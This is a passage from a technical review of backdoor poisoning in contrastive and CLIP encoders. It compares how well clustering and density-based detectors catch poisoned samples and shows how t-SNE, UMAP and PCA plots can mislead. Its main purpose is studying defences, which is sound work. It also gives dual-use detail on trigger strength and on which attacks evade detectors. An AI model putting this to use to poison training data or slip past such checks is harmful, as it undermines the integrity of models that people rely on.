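In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li and colleagues, who also developed CTRL, tested whether these regularities also hold in contrastive learning. They ran matched attacks on supervised and contrastive learning, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. In both settings, they poisoned 1% of the training data by adding a trigger to images of the target class, using either CTRL's frequency pattern or a 5 × 5 patch. The supervised version kept the correct labels. They also tested a supervised attack with false labels and a different generated trigger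 for each image.

In supervised training, the loss on poisoned samples dropped well before the loss on clean ones, but with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, the two losses fell at similar speeds.

To compare the embeddings, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio. They take n images from each class and n poisoned samples, and treat the poisoned samples as an extra class. They then take m other clean images of the target class and find the k nearest neighbours of each among the first set. The ratio for a class c is the share of all these neighbours that belong to c:

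$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\text{number of image } i\text{'s } k \text{ neighbours in class } c\big)$$

In a hypothetical example, two clean target-class images have five neighbours each. The first has 2 poisoned neighbours, 2 from the target class and 1 from another class. The second has 1 poisoned neighbour, 3 from the target class and 1 from another class. Over all ten neighbours, the ratio is 3/10 (30%) for the poison and 5/10 (50%) for the target class.

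With MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio was about 31% for both the poison and the target class itself, so a clean target-class image was about as likely to have a poisoned neighbour as a clean one from its own class. If neighbours were random, each of the 101 groups would get about 1%. In labelled training, the ratio for the poison was no higher than for an unrelated class. The reported settings are n = 800 and m = 1,000, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so these values cannot be right for that dataset unless images were sampled repeatedly.

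The ratio counts only the neighbours of clean images, so poisoned samples could still lie unusually close to one another. The same study proposes a density filter based on this idea.

### Why a stronger trigger can fail

In labelled training, a stronger trigger raised the attack success rate until it levelled off near 100%, but in contrastive learning the rate rose and then collapsed. The table shows this for patches of different widths on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Random guessing would give a success rate of about 10%.

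| Patch width | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A label links the trigger to its class even if the trigger hides the rest of the picture. A contrastive encoder trains without labels, so it can link the trigger to birds only through the bird features in the poisoned images. If the trigger is too weak, those features dominate and the encoder barely learns the trigger. If it is too strong, the poisoned images resemble one another but not birds, and their embeddings move away from the target class. The entanglement ratio rose and fell with the success rate, as the mixing did in the CTRL paper.

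This is a problem for cluster-based detection, because poison that separates cleanly from the target class tends to make a weak backdoor. The attacks that most need detecting are those whose poisoned samples are entangled with the target class. The individual figures are noisy, however. The study reports a 57.0% success rate for a 5 × 5 patch with SimCLR in one place and 33.2% in another.

### How the detectors did on CIFAR-10

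The table gives the share of poison that each detector caught in labelled training and with SimCLR. "Frequency" is CTRL's trigger.

| Detector and setting | Frequency, labelled | Frequency, SimCLR | Patch, labelled | Patch, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based, 1% of samples isolated | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| SCAn, 0.5% false positives | 63.0% | 28.0% | 51.5% | 28.4% |
| SCAn, 2% false positives | 68.0% | 28.0% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
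| STRIP, 2% false positives | – | 2.0% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Loss-based isolation became nearly ineffective. For comparison, isolating 1% of the samples at random would catch about 1% of the poison. Some signal remained when the defender isolated more samples. Isolating 20% of them, or 10,000 images, caught 63.6% of the frequency poison, about 318 of 500 poisoned images.

Activation clustering is not in the table because it failed at an earlier stage. Li and colleagues gave it the true labels, but the target class had a lower silhouette score than clean classes such as class 5, so the method identified the wrong class as poisoned.

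SCAn's results are less one-sided. At a 2% false positive rate, it detected 76.7% of the patch-poisoned samples in SimCLR, not far below the 85.5% it detected in training with labels. However, half the samples in this test were poisoned, far more than a defender would normally face.

STRIP did no better than chance with SimCLR, but entanglement may not be the main reason, because STRIP also detected only 5.9% of the patch poison in labelled training. It detected 59.8% when the labelled attack used false labels instead of correct ones.

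*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested several of the same methods separately on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of poisoned samples caught, with the false positive rate in brackets. The Beatrix detector compares correlations between features.

| Detector | Labelled, average of 7 attacks | SimCLR, average of 3 attacks | SimCLR, CTRL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 51.9% (3.6%) | 0.6% (5.8%) | 1.2% (1.5%) |
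| Activation clustering | 48.9% (32.0%) | 17.8% (26.1%) | 36.8% (21.3%) |
| Loss-based isolation | 60.4% (3.2%) | 10.7% (5.5%) | 20.2% (1.3%) |
| Beatrix | 70.4% (1.5%) | 25.7% (6.1%) | 73.4% (2.8%) |

The averages cover different attacks, so this comparison is looser than Li and colleagues', but it supports the same conclusion. In SimCLR, spectral signatures even flagged a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones, so the poisoned samples were not outliers along the main direction of variation.

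The averages for SimCLR exaggerate the problem, because two of the three attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Pan and colleagues point out that such weak backdoors leave little to detect. Against CTRL, which succeeded 81.4% of the time, Beatrix detected most of the poisoned samples. Entangled samples can therefore differ from clean ones in ways that clustering does not detect.

Pan and colleagues' own detector, also named ASSET, caught 95.0% of poisoned samples on average, with 0.5% false positives. It trains a separate network to have a low loss on 1,000 trusted clean images and a high loss on the suspect data. The two goals largely cancel out for clean samples, while poisoned samples keep a high loss. Unlike activation clustering, it needs a trusted clean set.

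### How far the finding extends

Li and colleagues tested the detectors only on CIFAR-10, so the claim that the detectors also fail on larger images is an extrapolation. The target was always class 0, and the poisoning rate was 1% by default. Entanglement was similar in other network designs, but the study did not include CLIP or MAE.

Training length also differed between the two settings, with 20 epochs (passes over the data) for the labelled networks and 500 for the contrastive ones. Li and colleagues chose these lengths so that both would reach about the same accuracy, roughly 82% on CIFAR-10. Matching accuracy makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but Tran and colleagues' fully trained classifiers reached about 92%. Li and colleagues' results don't show how much of the separation in labelled training would change if the networks trained for longer.

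Training with labels does not guarantee separation. *FLARE* (2024) examined each layer of networks trained with labels. Under a version of BadNets that moves triggered images of every class to a different class, poisoned samples were separate from clean ones in the shallow and middle layers, but less so in the deep layers, which most cluster-based detectors use. Under a similar version of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, there was no clear separation in most layers. Qi and colleagues designed attacks to remove the separation by giving some triggered images their correct labels. This forces the network to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. Contrastive learning has the same effect without this step.

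Self-supervised learning does not guarantee entanglement either. *IPBA* (2025) plotted embeddings from federated self-supervised training and found that the triggered images of WaNet and BadEncoder lay far from the clean data. The BadEncoder result agrees with *DSBA*. BadEncoder moves images through its own loss rather than through the target-class features that entangle CTRL's poison. *IPBA* also reports "feature entanglement", but it uses the term for overlap between triggered images and the altered copies used in training, so this finding does not replicate Li and colleagues' result.

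More recent work largely accepts that result. Kuniyilh and Machacy argue in their 2026 review that defences for contrastive learning must account for the geometry of embedding space. *DEFUSE* (2026) cites earlier evidence that most detectors designed for labelled training are ineffective in self-supervised settings. It also describes newer methods that cluster the embeddings, treat the clusters as labels and apply the old detectors. But missing labels are only part of the difficulty, because activation clustering selected the wrong class in Li and colleagues' test even with the true labels.

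## What can a two-dimensional plot of embeddings show?

Papers on backdoored encoders often use a scatter plot to argue that poisoned samples separate from clean ones or mix with them. An embedding may have 512 numbers, so researchers first project each one onto two dimensions, which loses information. A gap or overlap in the plot can come from the encoder, but also from the projection or the choice of points to plot.

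### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it. The plot shows each embedding's position along these two directions. Two points can look closer together in the plot than they are in the full space, but never farther apart, so a gap in the plot also exists in the full space. An overlap is less informative because the groups may differ in a direction that PCA left out.

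Whether a plot shows the poisoned samples as a separate group also depends on their share of the plotted points. In the spectral signatures example, the main direction of variation ran between the poisoned and clean samples at 10% poison but followed the pose at 1%. If lighting varies as much as pose, a PCA plot of those embeddings shows two groups only when poison makes up more than about 4% of the points. Below that, the axes are pose and lighting, and the poisoned samples overlap with the clean ones. A researcher who adds poisoned samples to make them easier to see can therefore reveal a gap that a random sample of the data would hide, even though the encoder is the same.

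### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It lays the points out afresh on a plane and tries to keep each point's neighbours close to it:

1. For each embedding x_i, convert its distances to the other embeddings into probabilities that add up to 1. Near neighbours get most of the total.
2. Average the probabilities in the two directions to get one value per pair, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n, where n is the number of points.
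3. Place the points on the plane and compute a matching value q_ij from their positions y_i.
4. Move the points step by step to reduce the mismatch C between the two sets of values.

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}\qquad C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

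The width σ_i determines how far away a point's neighbours can be. Users set it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours per point, and the program adjusts every σ_i to match. Formally, the perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy, in bits, of the point's probabilities. If 30 neighbours each have a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Typical settings range from 5 to 50.

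The two kinds of error affect the mismatch C very differently. If a pair has p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, the plot has separated close neighbours, and the pair adds 0.023 to C. If the values are swapped, the plot has placed distant points close together, and the pair changes C by only −0.002. Minimising C therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together but does little to make the distances between groups accurate.

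### UMAP

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville described in *UMAP* (2018), starts by building a graph. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives the link from i to j the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets σ_i so that the weights from i add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, even if it is far away.

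The weights from i to j and from j to i usually differ, so UMAP combines them into w_ij + w_ji − w_ij w_ji. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6. UMAP then arranges the points on a plane by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen others apart. Like t-SNE, it mainly preserves neighbourhoods, but it can also add a new image to an existing plot, which standard t-SNE cannot do.

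### How t-SNE distorts groups

In the following example, t-SNE shows a gap that has almost vanished from the data. The example has two groups of embeddings, with members of the same group 1 unit apart and members of different groups 5 units apart. The silhouette score, which activation clustering uses to measure separation, is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

The squared distances are 1 and 25. If every point also differs from all the others along an axis of its own, this can add 9,999 to each squared distance. The distances then become 100 and about 100.12, and the silhouette score falls to 0.001. But the t-SNE plot doesn't change, because the addition multiplies the numerator and denominator of p_{j|i} by the same factor.

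Real embeddings can come close to this example, since independent variation spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Each point's nearest neighbours still belong to its own group, and the plot shows this correctly. But k-means relies on overall distances, which would be nearly the same within groups as between them. A clear island of poisoned samples in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't mean that a clustering detector would find them.

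*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot cannot reliably show how strongly the data cluster or how extreme an outlier is. The probabilities that t-SNE assigns to an outlier's neighbours add up to 1 however far away the outlier lies, so t-SNE still links it to the nearest ones.

t-SNE loses density in a similar way. Suppose one group is a copy of another at a tenth of the scale, and the two are far apart. t-SNE makes the σ's in the small group a tenth as large, which gives both groups the same probabilities, so they appear about the same size in the plot. Poisoned samples may be packed more tightly or more loosely than clean ones, and a t-SNE plot is a poor way to detect this difference.

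A small group of poisoned samples can also disappear into the clean data in the plot. At a perplexity of 30, a sample in a group of ten has only nine others in its group, so some of its probability must go to clean points, however distant they are, which can pull the group towards them.

With a very low perplexity, t-SNE can show groups that are not in the data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed distinct clumps.

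The layout also depends on where the points start. Kobak and Linderman (2021) found in *Initialization Is Critical for Preserving Global Data Structure in Both t-SNE and UMAP* that t-SNE and UMAP preserve the large-scale arrangement of the data much better from an informative starting layout, such as a PCA plot, than from a random one. Two clusters may therefore be neighbours in one run and at opposite ends of the plot in another.

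### The published plots

The table compares published t-SNE plots of clean and backdoored embeddings. One is from *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025), which studies federated learning with CLIP. The clients leave CLIP unchanged and train only a prompt, a short set of vectors that CLIP's text encoder takes as input along with each class name.

| Plot | One point is | Clean points | Poisoned or triggered points | Pattern reported |
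|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, MoCo v2 | A test image | 500 | 50 | Triggered images near the target class |
| Huang and colleagues, with labels | A training image | About 4,750 | About 2,500 | Poison in a separate cluster |
| Huang and colleagues, SimCLR | A training image | About 4,750 | About 750 | Poison beside its true class |
| Li and colleagues, CTRL paper | A test image | – | – | Separate with labels, mixed with the target class in SimCLR |
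| Li and colleagues, later comparison | An image | – | – | Separate with labels, mixed with the target class in contrastive learning |
| Qian and colleagues | One image embedded by one model | 41 | 10 | Backdoored models in a tight group among honest ones |
| Khan and colleagues | An image | – | – | Clear divide between clean and triggered images |

A dash means the plot's description includes no number. The counts for Huang and colleagues are for BadNets and are based on an assumed poisoning rate of 5%, the rate in their main experiments.

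These patterns don't contradict each other, because the plots show different kinds of images. Saha and colleagues plotted triggered test images, so overlap with the target class is a sign that the backdoor works. Huang and colleagues plotted poisoned training images, and for the BadNets images, overlap with their true class is a sign that the backdoor failed.

The type of training explains another part of the difference, but the two plots in the CTRL paper don't isolate its effect. Li and colleagues put the trigger on images of every class for labelled training, but only on target-class images for SimCLR. Their later comparison used target-class images in both settings and found the same contrast, so the labels are a more likely cause than the choice of images.

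### One image, 51 models

Qian and colleagues gave the same picture of the digit one to 40 honest models, 10 backdoored models and the current global model, then plotted the 51 embeddings. The backdoored models' embeddings lay close together, inside the region that the honest models' embeddings covered. The result was similar whether the clients' data came from the same distribution or from different ones.

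Qian and colleagues attribute this to the attackers' shared goal. Each backdoored model learns to embed triggered images near the same reference image, which also shifts the embeddings of clean images somewhat. Another term in the attackers' loss keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those from a clean global model, so the backdoored models stay close to the honest ones. Honest clients have no shared reference image, and their embeddings scatter more.

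The plot therefore shows clusters of models and gives no information about whether poisoned images cluster. It is also sensitive to the perplexity. With only 51 points, a common default of 30 would make each neighbourhood cover more than half the plot. Because t-SNE tends to even out density, similarities in the full space are needed to confirm that the group is tight. Qian and colleagues' detector computes these similarities.

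### A divide without a backdoored encoder

Khan and colleagues plotted the embeddings of photographs and of copies with a trigger added, a noise pattern too faint for people to notice. The clean and triggered images formed separate groups, both for Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and for Oxford Flowers. If the noise had barely moved the embeddings, each photograph would probably lie beside its own copy, so the separation is good evidence that CLIP's image encoder responds strongly to the noise.

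The plot is not evidence of a backdoor in the image encoder, because the attack leaves that encoder unchanged. The attackers optimize only the noise and the prompt, and the prompt acts on the text side. With a clean prompt, the image embeddings and the plot would be the same. The same applies to the attack in *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which also trains a trigger and a prompt while both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen.

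The divide doesn't show that the triggered images were classified as the target either. In Khan and colleagues' federated experiments without a defence, only 41.7% of the triggered flower photographs were classified that way.

### How close is "near the target class"?

Saha and colleagues chose ten random classes from ImageNet-100, including the target, and plotted 50 triggered images with 500 clean ones. The target is "tabby cat" in the caption but Rottweiler in the text. This matters because, with MoCo v2, the classifier assigned about 30% of patched test images to the target when it was "tabby cat", but about 9% when it was Rottweiler. At those rates, it would assign about 15 of the 50 triggered images to a "tabby cat" target, or about 5 to a Rottweiler target.

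If most of the 50 lie near the target class, many must still be on the other side of the classifier's boundary. The plot can show that the trigger moves images toward the target class, but it does not reliably indicate how often the attack succeeds.

Leaving out 90 classes may also make the movement look more precise than it is. In the full-ImageNet version of the attack, many patched images went to other dog breeds. If a plot includes Rottweilers but no other dogs, an image that the encoder places among Dobermans will probably appear next to the Rottweilers.

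### Too much poison, and colours a defender doesn't have

In their plots of supervised training, Huang and colleagues drew all the poisoned images but only 10% of the clean ones, for readability. At a 5% poisoning rate, this raises the poisoned share of the points to about 34%. For SimCLR, they drew 30% of the poisoned images, which makes the share about 14%. The supervised plot, where the poisoned images form a cluster, therefore has more than three times as many poisoned points as the SimCLR plot, where they don't. The extra points make the cluster easier to see, though they probably don't explain the whole difference.

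Researchers have a good reason to plot extra poisoned samples, because a random sample of the training data would contain very few. At Saha and colleagues' poisoning rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 500 training images would contain only two or three. At the 0.01% rate that Huang, Erfani and colleagues used for CLIP, a sample of 10,000 would contain one on average. A plot with added poisoned samples shows where the encoder puts them, but not whether a defender who plotted the dataset would notice them.

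Triggered test images have no true rate to match, because the attacker decides how many to send. A defender might see one among a million ordinary inputs, but fifty at once would form a visible group much more easily.

The colours help the reader in a similar way. Li and colleagues, for instance, show triggered images in black and clean target-class images in red. A defender searching an unlabelled dataset doesn't know which images belong to which group, so all the points would be the same colour. If the poisoned images were mixed with the target class, they wouldn't stand out. Even a separate cluster would be ambiguous, because clean classes can split too. Indoor and outdoor photographs of one dog breed might form separate groups.

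### Backdoors that survive in two dimensions

Kreza and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, attacked systems that reduce the dimensionality of data before classifying it. Even with the data reduced to two dimensions, the attacks reached success rates of 95% with an autoencoder and 75% with UMAP. Two numbers per image can carry enough information for a trigger to work, so compressing the data this far is not a reliable defence.

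A defender may not be able to find the poison by looking at the two-dimensional data, even when the attack succeeds there. A classifier divides the plane into regions, and an attack succeeds whenever a triggered input falls anywhere in the target class's region. The triggered inputs could form a separate cluster in that region, which a defender might notice, or they could be mixed in with the clean target-class points, where a defender could not pick them out. The attack can have a 95% success rate in either case.

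So the success rate after projection can be high whether detection is easy or fails completely. For the same reason, a UMAP plot in which nothing looks suspicious is weak evidence that the data are clean.

### Checks that make a plot more informative

A plot of the same images from a clean encoder is probably the most useful addition. In the one Saha and colleagues provided, the triggered images spread almost evenly instead of gathering near the target class. This makes it much more likely that the backdoor caused the movement, not just the appearance of the patch. For Khan and colleagues, the equivalent control would use an honest prompt. That plot would look the same, showing that the divide comes from the noise.

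Researchers can also repeat a plot with several perplexities and starting layouts, and with fewer poisoned points. A pattern that appears at only one setting is weak evidence. Adding a PCA plot takes little compute, and any gap it shows also exists in the full embedding space. Researchers should report the share of the total variance that its two axes capture. If that share is small, an overlap in the plot is very weak evidence that the groups overlap in the full space.

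As another control, researchers could colour a random set of clean images as if they were poisoned. If readers can't tell this plot from the real one, the real one doesn't support the claim that poisoned images separate from clean ones. To test whether a defender could use the pattern, they could remove the colours and ask someone to mark the suspicious points.

A plot can also vary with the encoder. Huang and colleagues tested an attack in which the trigger could change every pixel, and optimized it so that poisoned images would form a separate cluster in the embeddings of one trained encoder. When the defence trained a new encoder on the poisoned data, the final attack success rate was only 1.0%. They think the trigger lost its effect because the new encoder had different weights. A cluster in one encoder's embeddings may therefore not appear in another's, even with the same data and training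 method.

Plots usually show only the last layer, but the choice of layer can matter. Li and colleagues cut a SimCLR encoder at four depths and put a classifier on each. The attack success rate rose from 15.2% at the shallowest cut to 86.4% at the deepest, while accuracy on clean images rose from 64.5% to 83.1%. They also measured how poisoned samples mixed with the target class at different depths and found a similar pattern throughout, which a plot of the last layer alone could not have shown.

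Those measurements used the full embeddings, which avoids the distortions of projection. Carlini and Terzis also used the full embeddings to compare the cosine similarity of pairs of patched images with that of ordinary pairs. A t-SNE plot might show the patched images as a group, but it could not show how similar they are.

A statistic computed in the full space may still not work as a detector. Li and colleagues need to know which samples are poisoned and which class is the target to compute the entanglement ratio. A defender needs a score that depends only on the embeddings, such as the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbours.

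## Are poisoned neighbourhoods denser or sparser than clean ones?

Two studies of poisoned encoders seem to give opposite answers. Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance between images within each group. The triggered images were by far the tightest group, with a normalised distance of 0.0 against at least 0.56 for every clean class. (The 0.0 is presumably the bottom of the scale rather than a sign that the embeddings were identical.) Huang and colleagues found that poisoned training images in CLIP had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. It matters when each finding holds, because removing the densest images would discard different data from removing the most isolated ones.

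The tight group is compatible with the entanglement that Li and colleagues also found. If the poisoned images form a compact cluster among the more spread-out target-class images, many clean images have poisoned neighbours, while the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are mostly other poisoned images.

### k-distance and SLOF

The k-distance of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, so a large value means a sparse neighbourhood. Some clean classes spread out more than others, which makes raw distances hard to compare across the embedding space. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares the k-distance of a point q with those of its k nearest neighbours, the set N_k(q):

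$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours. A high score means they are sparser.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. Four clean images lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, a poisoned one lies at 10, and k is 2. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are at 3 and 2, so its k-distance is 8. Those two neighbours have k-distances of 2 and 1, so the poisoned image's SLOF is (8/2 + 8/1)/2 = 6. The clean images score between 0.75 and 2.

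Adding two more poisoned images, at 10.1 and 10.2, changes the result completely.

| Poisoned images | k | k-distance, clean | k-distance, poisoned | SLOF, clean | SLOF, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–2 | 8 | 0.75–2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1–2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.75–2 | 0.5–1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 7–7.2 | 0.78–1.33 | 1.43–1.48 |

In the second row, the two nearest neighbours of each poisoned image are the other two poisoned images. Their k-distances fall far below those of the clean images, and their SLOF scores become ordinary because SLOF compares each poisoned image with neighbours that are packed just as tightly. With k = 3, the third neighbour of each poisoned image is a clean image about 7 units away, so the poisoned images look sparse again.

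The same poison can therefore look sparse or dense, depending on k and the number of poisoned images. SLOF can also miss a dense group with more than k members because most of them get scores near 1, although the group is still detectable from their raw k-distances.

### DAO

A ratio of distances is only a crude comparison of densities. Density is the number of points per unit of volume, and in m dimensions volume grows with the m-th power of the radius. On a surface, where m is 2, doubling the k-distance means a quarter of the density. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, correct for this by raising each ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimension (LID) at the neighbour. They call the resulting score DAO:

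$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

The LID describes how quickly a growing ball around a point takes in other points. If the count rises from n₁ to n₂ as the radius goes from r₁ to r₂, a rough estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}\approx\frac{\ln(n_2/n_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

If doubling a ball's radius quadruples the number of points inside it, the LID is 2. SLOF in effect assumes a LID of 1 everywhere, which is correct for images on a line. If the neighbours' LID were 2, the isolated image in the example would score (4² + 8²)/2 = 40 instead of 6.

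Anderberg and colleagues tested the correction on pairs of artificial clusters with different dimensions. DAO stayed accurate as the difference in dimension grew, while plain k-distance lost almost 0.01 of AUROC relative to DAO for each dimension of difference. They note that a density ratio below 1 is also abnormal, since it indicates an unusual concentration of points. But their method flags only sparse points, and Huang and colleagues use it the same way.

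### Counting the poison in a batch

Huang and colleagues train CLIP on the suspect data, draw random batches, and search for each image's neighbours only among the images and captions in its batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 contains about 0.1 poisoned images on average. If a batch does contain one, the probability that the other 1,023 images are all clean is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. In that case, the poisoned image's neighbours are clean images that lie far from it.

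Li and colleagues searched all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 500 of these are poisoned, so each poisoned image has 499 others that can be its close neighbours.

The difference comes from the batches as well as the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.01%, Huang and colleagues' full dataset, a collection of captioned web images called CC3M, contains about 230 poisoned images. A search of the full dataset with k = 16 might therefore find a dense group in the same embeddings where a random batch would contain only a single outlier. Near-copies of one birthday-cake picture, an accidental backdoor in CC3M, also ranked among the top outliers even though there are 798 of them, which is less than one per batch on average. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned images as tightly clustered and far from clean data, which is consistent with both results.

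If poisoned images looked sparse only because there were too few of them to fill the list of neighbours, the signal would disappear at a predictable poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues ran their detector with k = 16 on batches of 2,048. At a poisoning rate of about 0.8%, a poisoned image shares its batch with 16 others on average, and these can fill its whole list of neighbours. The table compares this prediction with the AUROCs in the study's appendix, which covers patch triggers at poisoning rates up to 10%.

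| Poisoning rate | Other poisoned images per batch | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99.29% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 69.82% |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00% | 99.87% | 99.66% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 63.00% | 64.88% | 1.18% |
| 10%, k = 256 | 205 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.00% |

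The last column, which uses the LID itself as the score, changes roughly where expected from the count. For an isolated image, the first neighbour is almost as far away as the sixteenth, so a small increase in the ball's radius takes in many points and the LID is high. An image with two poisoned neighbours close by and fourteen clean ones far away has a low LID. From a rate of 1% upwards, poisoned images almost always score below clean ones. A defender could reverse the ranking and detect them nearly perfectly, but would need to know that the rate was high enough.

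SLOF's fall at 10% poisoning and its recovery with k = 256 are also consistent with this, since 256 exceeds the number of other poisoned images in a batch (205). That count excludes the poisoned images' captions, which might also be close neighbours.

The simple count predicts that k-distance and SLOF will fail at a poisoning rate of about 1%, but both worked almost perfectly at 5%. Even with about 100 other poisoned images in the batch, a poisoned image was farther from its sixteenth neighbour than clean images were from theirs. These poisoned images must therefore have been packed less tightly, relative to clean ones, than those in the SimCLR encoder, possibly because CLIP's poisoned images show many different subjects while SimCLR's all show the target class. Huang and colleagues found that the k-distances of poisoned images shrink sharply as the rate rises, so the number of poisoned images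 has the predicted effect, but a weaker one than the simple count implies.

An image also has to be far from the clean data to look isolated. With SimCLR, poisoned images mix with the target class, so even the only poisoned image in its batch would probably have clean target-class images nearby and a normal k-distance. This may be why Huang and colleagues' detector scored close to chance against the patch attack on an image-only encoder in the *DEFUSE* comparison.

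### Detection scores on CLIP

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on each of two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives AUROCs on CC3M for four of the attacks. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, except for the clean-label attack (0.07%) and the patch attack on ResNet-50 (0.01%).

| Poison | ResNet-50, k-distance | ResNet-50, SLOF | ResNet-50, DAO | ViT-B/16, k-distance | ViT-B/16, SLOF | ViT-B/16, DAO |
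|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% | 98.48% | 96.42% | 95.27% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.82% | 99.88% | 99.88% | 99.68% | 88.43% | 84.50% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.50% | 98.74% | 98.76% | 78.28% | 86.16% | 86.81% |
| Patch, clean label | 96.75% | 97.10% | 97.06% | 69.22% | 71.48% | 70.82% |

With ResNet-50, the choice of score hardly matters. An isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that only a few splits isolate, also reached 99.73% on the patch attack. It does not compare points with their local neighbourhoods, so the poisoned images must be outliers in the data as a whole.

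With ViT-B/16, k-distance did better than SLOF on five of the ten attacks and worse on the other five. When the trigger was an overlaid picture, k-distance flagged 0.07% of the clean images at the threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned ones, while SLOF flagged 62.72%. DAO has the better theoretical justification, but it never did much better than SLOF in these tests and sometimes did worse.

The clean-label attack puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target, so the poisoned images resemble those used against image-only encoders. If poison is detectable because it lies far from clean data, this attack should be the hardest to detect. SLOF's detection score was indeed lowest for this attack with both encoders, and again with ResNet-50 on two other datasets, CC12M (89.73%) and RedCaps (89.25%). To catch 95% of this poison on CC3M, SLOF had to flag 11.23% of the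 clean images with ResNet-50 and 79.08% with ViT-B/16, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary patch attack on ResNet-50.

The clean-label backdoor in ViT-B/16 was also weak, with a success rate of 19.0%, so there may have been less to detect. But weakness alone doesn't explain the low score, because an image-warping trigger that succeeded only 12.2% of the time with the same encoder still got a SLOF score of 96.59%.

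Huang and colleagues suggest training a ResNet-50 model just for detection, then using the cleaned data to train any other encoder. Computing their local scores on CC3M took about 15 minutes with four A100 GPUs, not counting the time to train the first model. Cognitive Distillation, a detector that searches for the smallest part of each image that preserves the model's output, took 11.2 hours. It also detected clean-label poison no better than chance with ResNet-50.

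### DBSCAN and OPTICS

To find dense poison in a SimCLR encoder, Li and colleagues embed all the training images, cluster the embeddings and remove the densest clusters. They mostly use DBSCAN, a clustering method with two settings: a radius ε and a minimum number of points N_min. It works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around each point. If the ball contains at least N_min points, call the point at its centre a core point.
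2. Put core points that lie within ε of each other in the same cluster.
3. Add any other point that lies within ε of a core point to that point's cluster.
4. Treat the remaining points as noise.

Unlike k-means, DBSCAN does not require the number of clusters in advance and can leave points unclustered. Reducing ε or raising N_min restricts the clusters to denser groups.

Li and colleagues set N_min to 30 or 100. To choose ε, they computed each image's average distance to its N_min nearest neighbours, sorted these averages and looked for the sharpest bend in the curve, which led them to 0.3. This procedure does not require knowing which images are poisoned. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

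| Poisoning rate | N_min | Poison found | Clean images flagged | Poisoned images found | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 483 of 500 | About 5,000 |
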